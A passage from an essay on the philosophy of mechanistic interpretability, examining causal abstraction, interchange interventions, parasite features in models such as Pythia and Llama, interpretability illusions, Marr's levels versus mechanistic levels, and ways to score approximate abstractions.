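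Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They also suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. A strict version of this requirement would rule out too many explanations. The XNOR circuit leaves out K1, and intervening on K1 changes the hand-built network's answer, yet the circuit seems a good description of that network.

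### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia experiment gives some support to this restriction, since the linear score rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

It also gives the intuitively right verdict on M*, the circuit whose output ignores its comparison of the first pair. The translation that turned M* into the XNOR circuit computed B2 as XNOR(D1, D2), which isn't linear. No linear map of D1 and D2 would work instead. Suppose one did, with separate coordinates for B1 and B2. After any swap, D2 would be the sum of a number p that depends only on B1's coordinate and a number q that depends only on B2's. Take one example of each value, and call the numbers p₀, p₁, q₀ and q₁. C copies D2, and it should be 1 when B1 equals B2 and 0 otherwise. This requires:

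- p₀ + q₀ = 1 and p₁ + q₁ = 1
- p₀ + q₁ = 0 and p₁ + q₀ = 0

Adding the two equations in the first line gives a total of 2 for the four numbers, while adding the two in the second gives 0, so the equations contradict each other. A linear map therefore can't compute XNOR, and it can succeed only if the network computes XNOR itself. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, even for someone who doubts that networks encode everything linearly.

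Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma, in which linear maps may miss real structure, more flexible maps may show structure that isn't there, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues say their results might lead one to prefer linear maps, but they can't justify this intuition formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task.

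Requiring a linear map also doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits. Méloux and colleagues mapped variables directly onto groups of units, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and two algorithms still fitted. Linear maps can pass interchange tests for the wrong reason, by activating pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

### The theorem as a result about control

Geiger and colleagues, who value abstraction under translation because it guarantees control, read the theorem more positively. They suggest treating its proof as a method for controlling the network in terms of any suitable algorithm, though the method may not be feasible in practice.

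The control is real, but the algorithm contributes little to it. To build the map in the sixteen-input example, someone has to work out the algorithm's answer for every swap and then find activations that produce it. Anyone who can find those activations could set them directly, without using the algorithm. The third assumption already guarantees that suitable activations exist.

Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's (1970), that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results narrow down what could be inside an agent, given that it succeeds. The theorem applies equally to every algorithm that solves the task, so it doesn't narrow down the choice among them.

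This limits what the positive reading can achieve, but it doesn't refute Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation. They can accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because they hold that some true claims of this kind explain little. They want an explanatory mapping to also help predict what the network will do in new situations.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

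Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what researchers could demand beyond abstraction under translation if they only wanted to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one time. But researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to predict what the network will do on other inputs or after further training. Many tasks also have no precise boundary. For example, the amounts in the price comparison task could be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, and nobody would regard this as a different kind of comparison. Work by Huang and colleagues (2025) suggests that variables located with linear maps can help predict behaviour on such variants.

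Poor generalization counts against the flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test prompts for indirect object identification, IIA was low on the test prompts. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find or change the variable. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample or apply it to unseen inputs.

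However, the maps for random models had already passed a weaker test of generalization, which used new prompts with familiar names. Researchers must judge how different the new inputs have to be. XOR on two bits has no new inputs to try, so they can't use generalization to choose between the two algorithms without extending the task.

A failure to generalize is also ambiguous, because the map might be an artefact of fitting, or it might describe the original inputs correctly while the network handles the new ones differently. For example, a child who compares faces by one method and arrows by another would fail a test of whether the first method generalizes to arrows, even though the child did use it on the faces.

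Good generalization can also mislead. A map that contained a capable language model could solve indirect object identification for any names, and would probably generalize well even when attached to a random network. Fitting the same kind of map to untrained networks would expose this. Researchers can also use the mapping to predict what the network does when nothing is patched, including its mistakes. Someone who believed the perfect score for a random Pythia model would expect it to answer ordinary prompts correctly, and a quick test would show that it doesn't.

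Together, these checks seem more useful than linearity alone, because they test whether the network or the map performs the computation. Passing them is evidence for a mapping, but another algorithm could pass them too.

### Whether mutual manipulability has the same problem

Craver's mutual manipulability criterion doesn't assign variables to parts, so no one can use it to map an algorithm onto a network. But it depends on what counts as a part, and a change of coordinates can make it as permissive as causal abstraction.

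Suppose we again add the idle unit U, which copies X1, to the thirteen-unit network. Now describe H1 and U with two new coordinates, Z1 = H1 + U and Z2 = U. This map is linear and one-to-one. Whenever the network runs normally, Z2 has the same value as the idle unit. But an intervention that changes Z2 and keeps Z1 fixed also has to change H1:

| Input | Intervention | H1, H2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
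| (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | set Z2 to 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | none | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | set Z2 to 1 | −1, 1 | 1 |

Z2 changes when X1 changes, and changing Z2 changes the answer, so Z2 passes both of Craver's original tests. It also meets the 2021 criterion. Changing X1 from 1 to 0 normally changes the answer from 1 to 0, but not if the experimenter holds Z2 at 1. Setting Z2 to 0 without changing X1 also changes the answer from 1 to 0. Z2 takes only its ordinary values throughout.

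Mechanists can reject Z2 by counting only units, or groups of units, as parts, but then the rotated coordinates in the "and" network aren't parts either. If they count coordinates as parts, they need another restriction to rule out Z2, just as causal abstraction needs a restriction on maps.

Once the parts and the allowed values are fixed, Craver's tests give one result for each part, so they have no direct counterpart to the 159 mappings. The tests avoid that ambiguity because they don't specify what each part computes. Anyone who tries to add those computations to a list of components faces the same choice that Méloux and colleagues faced among hundreds of labellings per circuit.

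## Mappings that pass interchange tests and fail ablation

Allowing only linear maps prevents a map from storing a table of the algorithm's answers. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can still match an algorithm that the network doesn't follow. A parasite feature combines two directions in a layer's activations. Inputs differ along the first direction, and pushing the activations along the second changes the output. The network doesn't connect the two directions, but the map does, so copying a value from a source input changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

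### Making gender control number

Their first example is an absurd algorithm that makes a verb singular or plural based on the gender of its subject. It continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that has learned English won't follow this rule.

Suppose we add a unit G to one layer of such a model. G is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and has no outgoing weights. Let N be the value along the direction that controls the verb, which is singular if N is negative and plural if N is positive. If N is −1 for singular subjects, then (G, N) is (−1, −1) for "the man" and (1, −1) for "the woman", and the model continues both with "is".

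We can also describe the layer with G and a new coordinate D = N − G. For "the man", D is 0. If we copy G from "the woman" and keep D at 0, N must become 1, and the model outputs "are". The swap succeeds even though nothing in the model uses G. The coordinate built from the idle unit U in the previous section worked the same way.

### Linear maps and rotations

A linear map can stretch distances. For example, if D = N − 3G is held fixed, changing G by 2 changes N by 6. A rotation preserves distances, so if two inputs differ only in G, a swap in rotated coordinates changes N by at most half of the difference in G. Copying a value along the direction halfway between G and N moves "the man" from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which isn't far enough to make the verb plural.

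Sutter and colleagues give separate sufficient conditions for the two kinds of map. For an invertible linear map to find a parasite feature, it is enough that:

- one direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a gap between them
- pushing the activations past a threshold along another, non-parallel direction produces one output, and pushing them past the opposite threshold produces the other
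- inputs in the same group are close together along the first direction, so that a stretch large enough to change the output for swaps between groups doesn't change it for swaps within a group

Rotations can find parasite features too, but the gap along the separating direction must also be large compared with the ordinary values along the steering direction, and inputs in the same group must vary little along both directions. If G were −2 and 2 in the example, the same rotated swap would move "the man" to (0, 1), and the verb would become plural.

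The proofs also assume that the unpatched network already gives the algorithm's answers, though the theorems don't list this assumption. Copying G from one sentence about a woman to another leaves the verb as "is", while the algorithm predicts "are", so the absurd algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the model. In their experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the output unchanged for such pairs.

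### Pythia and the verb

The experiments used maps slightly more flexible than the plain rotations in DAS. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies a linear map to only two of the rotated coordinates. The experimenters copied one of these two coordinates between inputs.

The maps were trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 new ones. In Pythia-1B, copying the learned coordinate made the subject's gender control the verb's number. This effect was strong in many layers, and stronger than with plain rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation.

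In GPT-2 Medium, however, the figure was about 12 for both kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasite features there. A direction that makes gender control verb number probably is a parasite feature, so the extra flexibility may not always be necessary.

### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would propose the gender algorithm as an explanation, so finding it does little harm. The second experiment uses a plausible algorithm for two-digit addition, which the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses as a test. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and a carry-one variable records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81.

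Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but plain rotations had failed to find the carry in it. The more flexible maps found a coordinate that passed the interchange test, with the best result in layer 20. Sutter and colleagues then ran three checks, and all three suggest the coordinate is parasitic.

First, they changed how much copying the carry had to shift the answer, replacing 10 with each number from 1 to 9. The maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. A carry that shifts the answer by 7 has no role in addition, so success with 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses the carry to add 10.

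Second, they moved prompts around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Prompts with and without a carry differed in their position along one diagonal, but the answer changed only when a prompt moved far enough along the other. All the ordinary prompts lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

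Third, they removed the whole plane from the activations:

| Activations removed in layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane that the map found | 98.8% |
| Random planes, average of ten | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The drop is slightly larger than for random planes, so the plane may have some influence. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a model that ignored the carry would get nearly half of its sums wrong if all pairs were equally common.

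The ablation doesn't prove that the plane is unused, because networks can compensate for missing components, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. But compensation has limits, since zeroing the 28 units that Feucht and colleagues found in layer 18 of the same model severely damaged its addition. If Llama adds the numbers in that layer, as their results suggest, it may no longer need a separate carry by layer 20.

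The interchange test missed all this because IIA uses only the output that the high-level model predicts, never its variables or the links between them. Muratore and Mathis (2026) make this point about IIA in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, and therefore train their own maps without a full algorithm. For the carry, they specify only the two possible sums and which one each swap should produce. This may be enough to find a way to control the answer, but the experiment with shifts from 1 to 9 shows that such control is possible even if the network uses no carry.

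### The earlier dispute about illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar failure. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
- output = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 carries the input to the output. h1 is disconnected, and h2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. If we patch along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h3 from the source.

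They found a comparable case in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification task from the previous section. DAS found a direction in one layer's hidden units, and patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Patching all of the layer's hidden units increased the preference by 8%. It would be strange for a layer to carry the variable if copying the whole layer didn't reduce the preference.

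Makelov and colleagues tested for an illusion by splitting the direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that changes their output, then patching only the second part. The reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in a transformer's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), it fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they consider that direction genuine.

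Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects h3 in the three-unit network. By their calculation, patching only the used part of h3 gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they don't rescale that part to length 1, as patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 passes, so they seem to be mistaken in claiming that rescaling would make the result worse. The illusory direction passes too, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and the used part of any direction lies along it. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works.

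Two of Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. First, the direction in GPT-2's hidden units made the model switch names in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent partial effect still matters, because several components may contribute to the behavior. Second, Wu and colleagues argue that using directions that have no effect through later weights is not a fault in itself, since ordinary inputs vary along those directions too.

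Parasite features avoid this last objection because neither direction has to be one that the network ignores. Sutter and colleagues consider them spurious because the two directions are causally unrelated, but they define this only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and a shift of 10 are not clearly so. The argument that the second pair is spurious therefore has to depend on the three checks.

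### What to remove, and what to copy

Ablation can mislead if an experimenter removes the wrong thing. These are the results of different interventions on the three-unit network when the input is 1 and the source is 5:

| Intervention | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Copy the value along the illusory direction | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Remove the illusory direction only | 0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0 |
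| Set h1 and h2 to zero | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Copy both h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |

Removing only the illusory direction changes the output from 1 to 0, which makes the direction look essential. The output changes because the removal activates h2, as the swap did. Removing or copying the whole plane has no effect.

Removing the whole plane wouldn't work in the gender example, because the plane contains N, which the model needs for ordinary agreement. Removing G alone would reveal the problem. Copying G and N together from "the woman" to "the man" would also reveal it, since N is the same in the two phrases.

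Craver's original criterion doesn't exclude the carry plane, because some changes to the plane change the answer and the plane's activity varies with the input. The plane does fail the stricter 2021 version, because removing it hardly affects addition and moving it among its ordinary values doesn't change the answer. An old kind of difference-making experiment therefore reveals a failure that isn't apparent from a high IIA. Geiger and colleagues' definition of abstraction doesn't require this experiment, because the plane's second coordinate belongs to the leftover group, on which the definition allows no interventions.

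### Activations outside their normal range

Another possible safeguard is to check whether a swap produces unusual activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that several common methods, including DAS, produce them. Unusual activations are harmless for many claims if later computations ignore the difference, but they are a problem if they activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In one of the paper's small networks, adding the average difference in activations between two classes changes the decision for one input only by activating a unit that is inactive for every ordinary input.

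Such a swap can also seem harmless in one context but change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing swaps in several contexts and reporting how far the patched activations differ from normal ones. In the price comparison experiment on Alpaca, they added a term to the training objective that reduced this difference without lowering IIA.

This check can miss a parasite feature. Copying G from "the woman" to "the man" gives (1, 1), which could be the model's ordinary state for "the women". The reverse swap gives (−1, −3), which would look unusual.

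### A combined protocol

A researcher who finds a promising coordinate could test it in these steps:

1. Check that the unpatched network gives the algorithm's answers, and test the swaps on new inputs.
2. Train the same kind of map to produce effects that make no sense, such as a carry that shifts the answer by 7. If it succeeds equally well, the original score is weak evidence.
3. Copy the whole plane or component that contains the coordinate, using source inputs that match the base in anything else it might carry. The predicted change should still occur.
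4. Remove the direction along which the inputs differ, and measure errors where the variable matters, such as sums with a carry. Compare the result with removing random directions.
5. If removal has little effect, check whether later components change what they contribute, which would suggest compensation.

The third step matters because ablation alone can't distinguish a parasite from a genuine component with a backup:

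| | Copying the coordinate | Copying the whole plane | Removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite feature | predicted change | no change | no errors |
| Genuine, no backup | predicted change | predicted change | errors |
| Genuine, with a backup that takes over when it is missing | predicted change | predicted change | few errors |

For the carry, the experiment that moved prompts around the plane comes close to the third step. Copying the whole plane from another prompt would move the activations to a point that an ordinary prompt occupies, and moving them to such points didn't change the answer. This supports the parasite interpretation over a genuine carry with a backup, but Llama could still represent a carry variable non-linearly or in another layer.

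## Constitution, implementation and two kinds of level

If a mapping passes every check in the protocol, the researcher may have established that the network carries out a certain algorithm, or that certain parts of the network make up the mechanism for its behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse because both connect something "high-level" with something "low-level", but "level" means something different in each.

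### Levels of mechanism

Scientists sort many things into levels, including sizes, theories and whole sciences. Craver, in *Levels* (2015), suggests three questions for working out what somebody means by the word:

- What kinds of thing are they sorting?
- What puts one thing at a higher level than another?
- What puts two things at the same level?

When people talk about levels of size, for example, they are sorting objects so that larger ones are at higher levels and those of similar size, such as puffins and porcupines, are at roughly the same level.

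Levels of mechanism contain wholes and their working parts. One thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. On this definition, the thirteen-unit network has at least three levels:

| Item | What it does |
|---|---|
| The whole network | answers 1 if both pairs match or neither does |
| H1 and H2 together | compare the first pair |
| H1 | becomes positive if X1 is larger than X2 |

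These levels are local to a particular mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether H1 is at a higher or lower level than a neuron in a worm. Craver therefore has no positive account of what puts two things at the same level, only an account of when they are not at different levels.

Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, considers this lack of a plausible criterion a serious defect and would rather talk about composition and scale. In the network, H3 and the pair H1 and H2 aren't at different levels, because neither is a component of the other. H3 and H1 aren't at different levels either, for the same reason. But H1 is at a lower level than the pair, so "not at different levels" doesn't sort the units into layers. *Defending Levels* calls giving up levels altogether an overreaction and recommends distinguishing the senses of the word. The missing criterion matters little here, because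 a claim that a part belongs to a mechanism concerns only that part and that whole.

A mechanism has no fixed number of levels either. Craver (2015), in *Mechanisms and Emergence*, accepts that there are many equally correct ways to draw the boundaries of mechanisms. For example, someone could skip the pair and treat H1 as a direct component of the network.

### Levels of abstraction

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to study a system that processes information. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies them to neural networks, and they also fit the thirteen-unit network:

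| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the thirteen-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | whether two pairs of objects show the same relation |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | it compares each pair, then compares the results |
| Implementation | How does a physical system carry out those steps? | with weighted sums and ReLU, on some computer |

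Each row describes the whole network, so moving down the table adds detail but doesn't move from a whole to its parts. *Philosophy of Neuroscience* treats Marr's levels as perspectives on one system, none of which can replace the others, and contrasts them with mechanistic levels, where a mechanism's components are at a lower level than the mechanism itself.

There can be more than three levels of abstraction. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a common way of training neural networks. Adam is a version of it with a particular schedule for updating the weights, and a Python program that runs Adam must also specify details such as the size of the updates. All three can describe the same training run.

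A higher-level description can stay true when the details change. According to *Marr's Three Levels*, this independence from detail is what matters, even if none of the alternatives exist. In the thirteen-unit network, the weights from K3 and K4 to the output are −0.99. Changing both to −0.5, or to any number between −1 and 0, would give the same answers under every intervention the mapping covers, so the XNOR circuit describes all of these networks equally well.

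### Two kinds of claim about one network

The two kinds of level can vary independently. The gate that computes B1 is a component of the XNOR circuit, so the gate and the circuit are at different levels of mechanism, but both belong to the same level of abstraction. Describing H1 as "active" instead of "exactly 1" changes the level of abstraction without switching between a part and a whole.

The claim that a network implements the XNOR circuit compares two descriptions of one network, so it is about levels of abstraction. The circuit and the network are at different levels, but neither is a part of the other. The claim that an attention head belongs to the mechanism for completing a sentence with the right name relates a language model's behaviour to one of the model's parts, so it is about levels of mechanism. This second claim can be true even if nobody knows the algorithm the model uses,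 and the same algorithm can run on networks that have no components in common.

*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* criticizes Marr for "two-levelism", the view that explanations of the mind come in two levels, the algorithm and the neurons. It points out that brains and computers have many mechanistic levels. This is a good objection to treating an algorithm as a whole and a network as its parts, but not to using Marr's levels for coarser and finer descriptions.

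The distinction also helps with a network's weights, which can't pass Craver's top-down test. Baumgartner and Casini consider whether the stable conditions of a causal process might belong to its "substrate" or "realizer", and point out that they would then be neither causes nor effects within it. The weights fit this description well. They determine how activations affect one another, so a complete implementation-level description must include them, but they are not among the activities that interact when the network runs.

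Confusing the two kinds of level can also mislead researchers who study trained networks. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Under some settings, one feature can split into several narrower ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports that people often see this as a problem because they assume a network has one true set of features. But if the narrower features only describe the same activity more finely, as "terrier" is finer than "dog", both lists can be correct. If the narrower features are supposed to be separate working parts, an experimenter should be able to show that each has its own effect on the behaviour.

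### "No computation without abstraction"

Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements a computational model only if the model is an abstraction under translation of the system, a principle they call "no computation without abstraction". The model must have a causal reading, with variables that someone could intervene on, so they don't count a purely mathematical definition of a function as a computational model. The principle is therefore mainly about Marr's algorithmic level.

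They consider abstraction necessary because they take computational explanation to be a kind of causal explanation. A causal explanation should imply what would happen if things were different, so the causal structure of the algorithm has to mirror that of the network.

This can rule out an algorithm even when all its outputs are right. For example, no translation of the thirteen-unit network's hidden layers recovers the regrouped circuit's intermediate values, so the network doesn't implement that circuit under any such translation.

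Geiger and colleagues leave open two reasons why abstraction might not be enough for implementation. First, an algorithm's variables may need the right meaning as well as the right causes and effects, a view the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation". Anyone who agrees with Fodor can take the principle to cover only "syntactic" implementation. Second, the principle allows any one-to-one translation, however complicated.

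They are still inclined to call abstraction sufficient, because it provides the control they want from a causal explanation. An experimenter could set one of the translated variables without disturbing the others, and the effects would match the algorithm's predictions. They accept that a good explanation often needs more, such as predictions about how the system will behave after further training. But these further requirements depend on how the system learns, and they follow Chalmers in thinking it useful to have a notion of implementation that is independent of learning.

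Separating implementation from good explanation in this way is reasonable, but it makes implementation easy to achieve. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout the XNOR circuit turns each gate into an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its inputs differ. Both circuits are constructive abstractions of the thirteen-unit network, and no intervention could distinguish them, because they differ only in the names of the values.

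In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues for a semantic view of computation by appealing to systems that implement several computations at once. If the physical facts don't determine which computation a system performs, what its states represent might. On that view, causal abstraction may be necessary for computation but isn't sufficient.

### Linking algorithms to mechanisms

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a way to connect the two kinds of level in 2011. On their requirement, a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if:

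- the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism for that phenomenon
- the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components

A model can predict perfectly and still fail this requirement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites Kaplan and Craver for the contrast between mechanistic models and merely descriptive ones, which don't aim to capture causal structure. The rule "answer 1 if the input contains an even number of ones" is a merely descriptive model of the thirteen-unit network. It is right on every input, but no hidden unit or group of hidden units carries the number of ones.

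The definition of constructive abstraction by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues makes the requirement more precise by using groups and functions to specify what "correspond" means. Interventions can then test the dependencies.

But Kaplan and Craver require the variables to correspond to features of the mechanism, while a mapping can use anything in the low-level model. For the circuit M*, the translation that recovers the XNOR algorithm relies on D1, which has no effect on the output. M* still implements the algorithm according to Geiger and colleagues' account. But D1 isn't part of the mechanism for hierarchical equality, so by Kaplan and Craver's requirement the algorithm doesn't explain how M* solves the task.

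*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* links the two differently, by requiring the stages of a faithful explanation to match the activations of the network's layers. It places this requirement at Marr's algorithmic level, though the requirement also specifies where each step happens. But its definition compares values only on ordinary inputs, so it can't rule out K3 as the unit that carries B1.

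In 2015, Gualtiero Piccinini defined a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain physical states, called vehicles, according to a rule. The rule depends only on some of the differences between the vehicles, regardless of their material, so an XNOR gate could use voltages or water pressure. On his account, a computational explanation is a mechanistic explanation that leaves out the material, and the two kinds of level form a single hierarchy.

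This excludes some cases that the abstraction principle allows. D1 contributes nothing to what M* does, so it isn't a working part of a computing mechanism. Training arguably gives a network the function of solving its task. A network with random weights has no such function, so even a perfect mapping wouldn't make it a system that computes the answer. Piccinini also accepts that one mechanism can implement several computations, and uses the mechanism's relations with its surroundings to determine which one is explanatory. If other systems treat the output 1 as meaning "same", that favours describing the thirteen-unit network with XNOR gates.

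*No computation without implementation?* (2022) objects that removing details from a physical description seems to give only a sparser physical description, not a mathematical or computational one. Causal abstraction partly answers this objection. The mapping treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value of B1 because they affect everything later in the network in the same way, and a device made of another material could have the same structure. But the mapping can't explain why B1 = 1 means "the first pair matches", since the circuit with swapped labels fits just as well. This is a gap only if computation needs meaning. Piccinini's account doesn't require computing systems to represent anything, so he can accept that shared structure is enough.

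### From a mapping to a mechanism

In the thirteen-unit network, the mapping seems to establish constitution as well as implementation. H1 and H2 are parts of the network, B1 is the only variable mapped to them, and their joint state determines its value. They affect the answer in the way the circuit requires. They also lie causally between the input and the answer, which makes them components on Craver and colleagues' 2021 account. They seem to need nothing more to make up the network's comparison of the first pair.

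This doesn't hold in general, because groups can contain idle units, translations can define variables that don't correspond to separate parts, and several algorithms can fit one network. The last problem is the least serious, because two algorithms can both describe a network correctly, just as people can draw the boundaries of its mechanisms in more than one way. An idle unit, however, doesn't contribute to the behaviour wherever the boundaries are drawn.

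Another difficulty is that "constitution" could refer to two relations here. One is between a group of units and a variable, as when H1 and H2 carry B1. The other, constitutive relevance, is between a part and the behaviour of the whole system, which in the XNOR circuit is the overall pattern leading from A1–A4 to C rather than any one variable. A mapping therefore specifies directly what carries B1, but only B1's place in the circuit lets it show that the group belongs to the mechanism. If the abstraction needs no translation, this can support a claim about the group as a whole, but not about each member.

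A mapping also can't determine where a mechanism ends. Baumgartner and Casini mention Smart's (2022) argument that when a person uses a wearable holographic device to predict protein structures, the device and its holograms are constituents of the person's thinking. Whether the argument succeeds is a question about constitution. Causal abstraction starts after a researcher has settled such questions by choosing the variables of the low-level model. If a language model uses a calculator, one researcher could include the calculator in the low-level model, another could treat its results as inputs, and both might find an exact abstraction.

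### What counts as a high-level intervention

Causal abstraction doesn't need the fat-handed interventions that critics found in Craver's original top-down test, because it defines an intervention on a high-level variable as a set of interventions on the network. For values that occur on ordinary inputs, the definition for B1 is:

| Intervention on the circuit | Corresponding interventions on the network |
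|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | set H1 and H2 to 0 and 0 |
| Set B1 to 0 | set H1 and H2 to 1 and 0, or to 0 and 1 |

An experimenter tests the mapping by carrying out an intervention from the right-hand column on the network and the one beside it on the circuit. B1 isn't a variable inside the network, so nothing has to act on H1 through B1. Each intervention can satisfy Woodward's conditions within its own model. The problem would return if B1, H1 and H2 were in the same causal model, because anything that changed B1 would also have to change H1 or H2.

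That is true only because the mapping computes B1 from H1 and H2. Baumgartner and Casini make a similar assumption about wholes, that a worm's response can't change unless some component changes. But for them, experiments on the worm are meant to find out which components these are. In causal abstraction, the researcher has to propose the components before the first experiment. The definition of an intervention on B1 already includes the relation between B1 and its parts, so the results can't reveal that relation independently, whereas Craver meant his experiments to discover which parts matter to a whole.

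The procedure isn't circular, because the results can show that the researcher's proposal was wrong, as they did when B1 was mapped to H1 alone.

A perfect match doesn't favour constitution unless something rules out cases like M*. Baumgartner and Casini infer constitution as the best explanation of their evidence, and someone could similarly argue that the best explanation for a perfect match is that the activity of H1 and H2 is the comparison. But the XNOR circuit also matches M* perfectly under translation, and there the part with the same value as B1 affects nothing.

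Causal abstraction can establish implementation, at least in the syntactic sense, but not constitution by itself. A researcher who wants to establish both also has to intervene on parts of the network identified independently of the algorithm, and check that those parts make a difference to the behaviour, individually or as members of a minimal set. Craver and colleagues would then count the parts as components if they lie causally between the input and the output, but Baumgartner and Casini would still see the results only as evidence of causal relations.

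The claim about implementation is also more detailed than the matching claim about components when two variables have separate directions but share the same units, as in the trained hierarchical equality network. For an attention head, the claim about components can come first, because ablation and patching may provide good evidence that the head contributes to a behaviour long before anyone has an algorithm with a variable for the head to carry.

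## Scoring an abstraction that holds only approximately

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and mappings onto trained networks rarely achieve it. Researchers therefore need to measure how far a mapping falls short, but the available measures can give the same mapping very different scores.

Mapping B1, the result of the first comparison, to the unit H1 alone gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 11/16, or 68.75%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading. The other scores given here for the thirteen-unit network are calculated from its formulas, not taken from published results.

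### Taking the worst case or the average

Beckers and colleagues start from a distance between states of the high-level model. The error of an abstraction is then

d(L, H) = min over τᵤ of max over u and i of distance( τ(L(u, i)), H(τᵤ(u), ω(i)) )

Here u is a setting of the inputs, i is an allowed intervention, and τᵤ translates low-level inputs into high-level ones. The formula uses the best available τᵤ and the worst combination of input and intervention. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact. The modeller chooses the distance and can give no weight to variables that don't matter for their purpose.

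For H1, let the distance be 0 if the network and the circuit give the same answer and 1 if they don't. The worst-case error is then 1, because at least one swap fails. K3 and a unit with no influence on the answer also get 1. The worst case is the right measure for someone who can't tolerate any failures, but with a distance of only 0 or 1, it gives every imperfect mapping the same score.

Beckers and colleagues also define a probabilistic version, which averages over inputs and then takes the worst intervention. If we treat swaps from sources with different first pairs as different interventions, H1 has these average errors:

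| First pair of the source | Average error over all bases |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1/4 |

The error is now 3/4. Another version uses the probability that the error exceeds some limit, which suits people who worry only about large errors.

Taking the worst case over interventions can be too pessimistic. Someone could set a room's temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do this. Beckers and colleagues therefore let the modeller weight the different ways of carrying out a high-level intervention by their probability. In the network, an experimenter can set B1 to 0 using a source that starts with (1, 0) or (0, 1). If these are equally likely, the average error is 3/8. Setting B1 to 1 has an average error of 1/4, so the worst high-level intervention has an error of 3/8. Averaging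 over both high-level interventions gives 5/16, which is 1 minus the IIA.

So the error of this mapping is 1, 3/4, 3/8 or 5/16, depending on where the measure averages and where it takes the worst case. In these calculations, the source determines the intended value of B1. On a strict reading, Beckers and colleagues' definition gives "set H1 to 0" the same counterpart for every source. If that counterpart is "set B1 to 1", the worst average error falls from 3/4 to 1/4, but the worst-case error is still 1.

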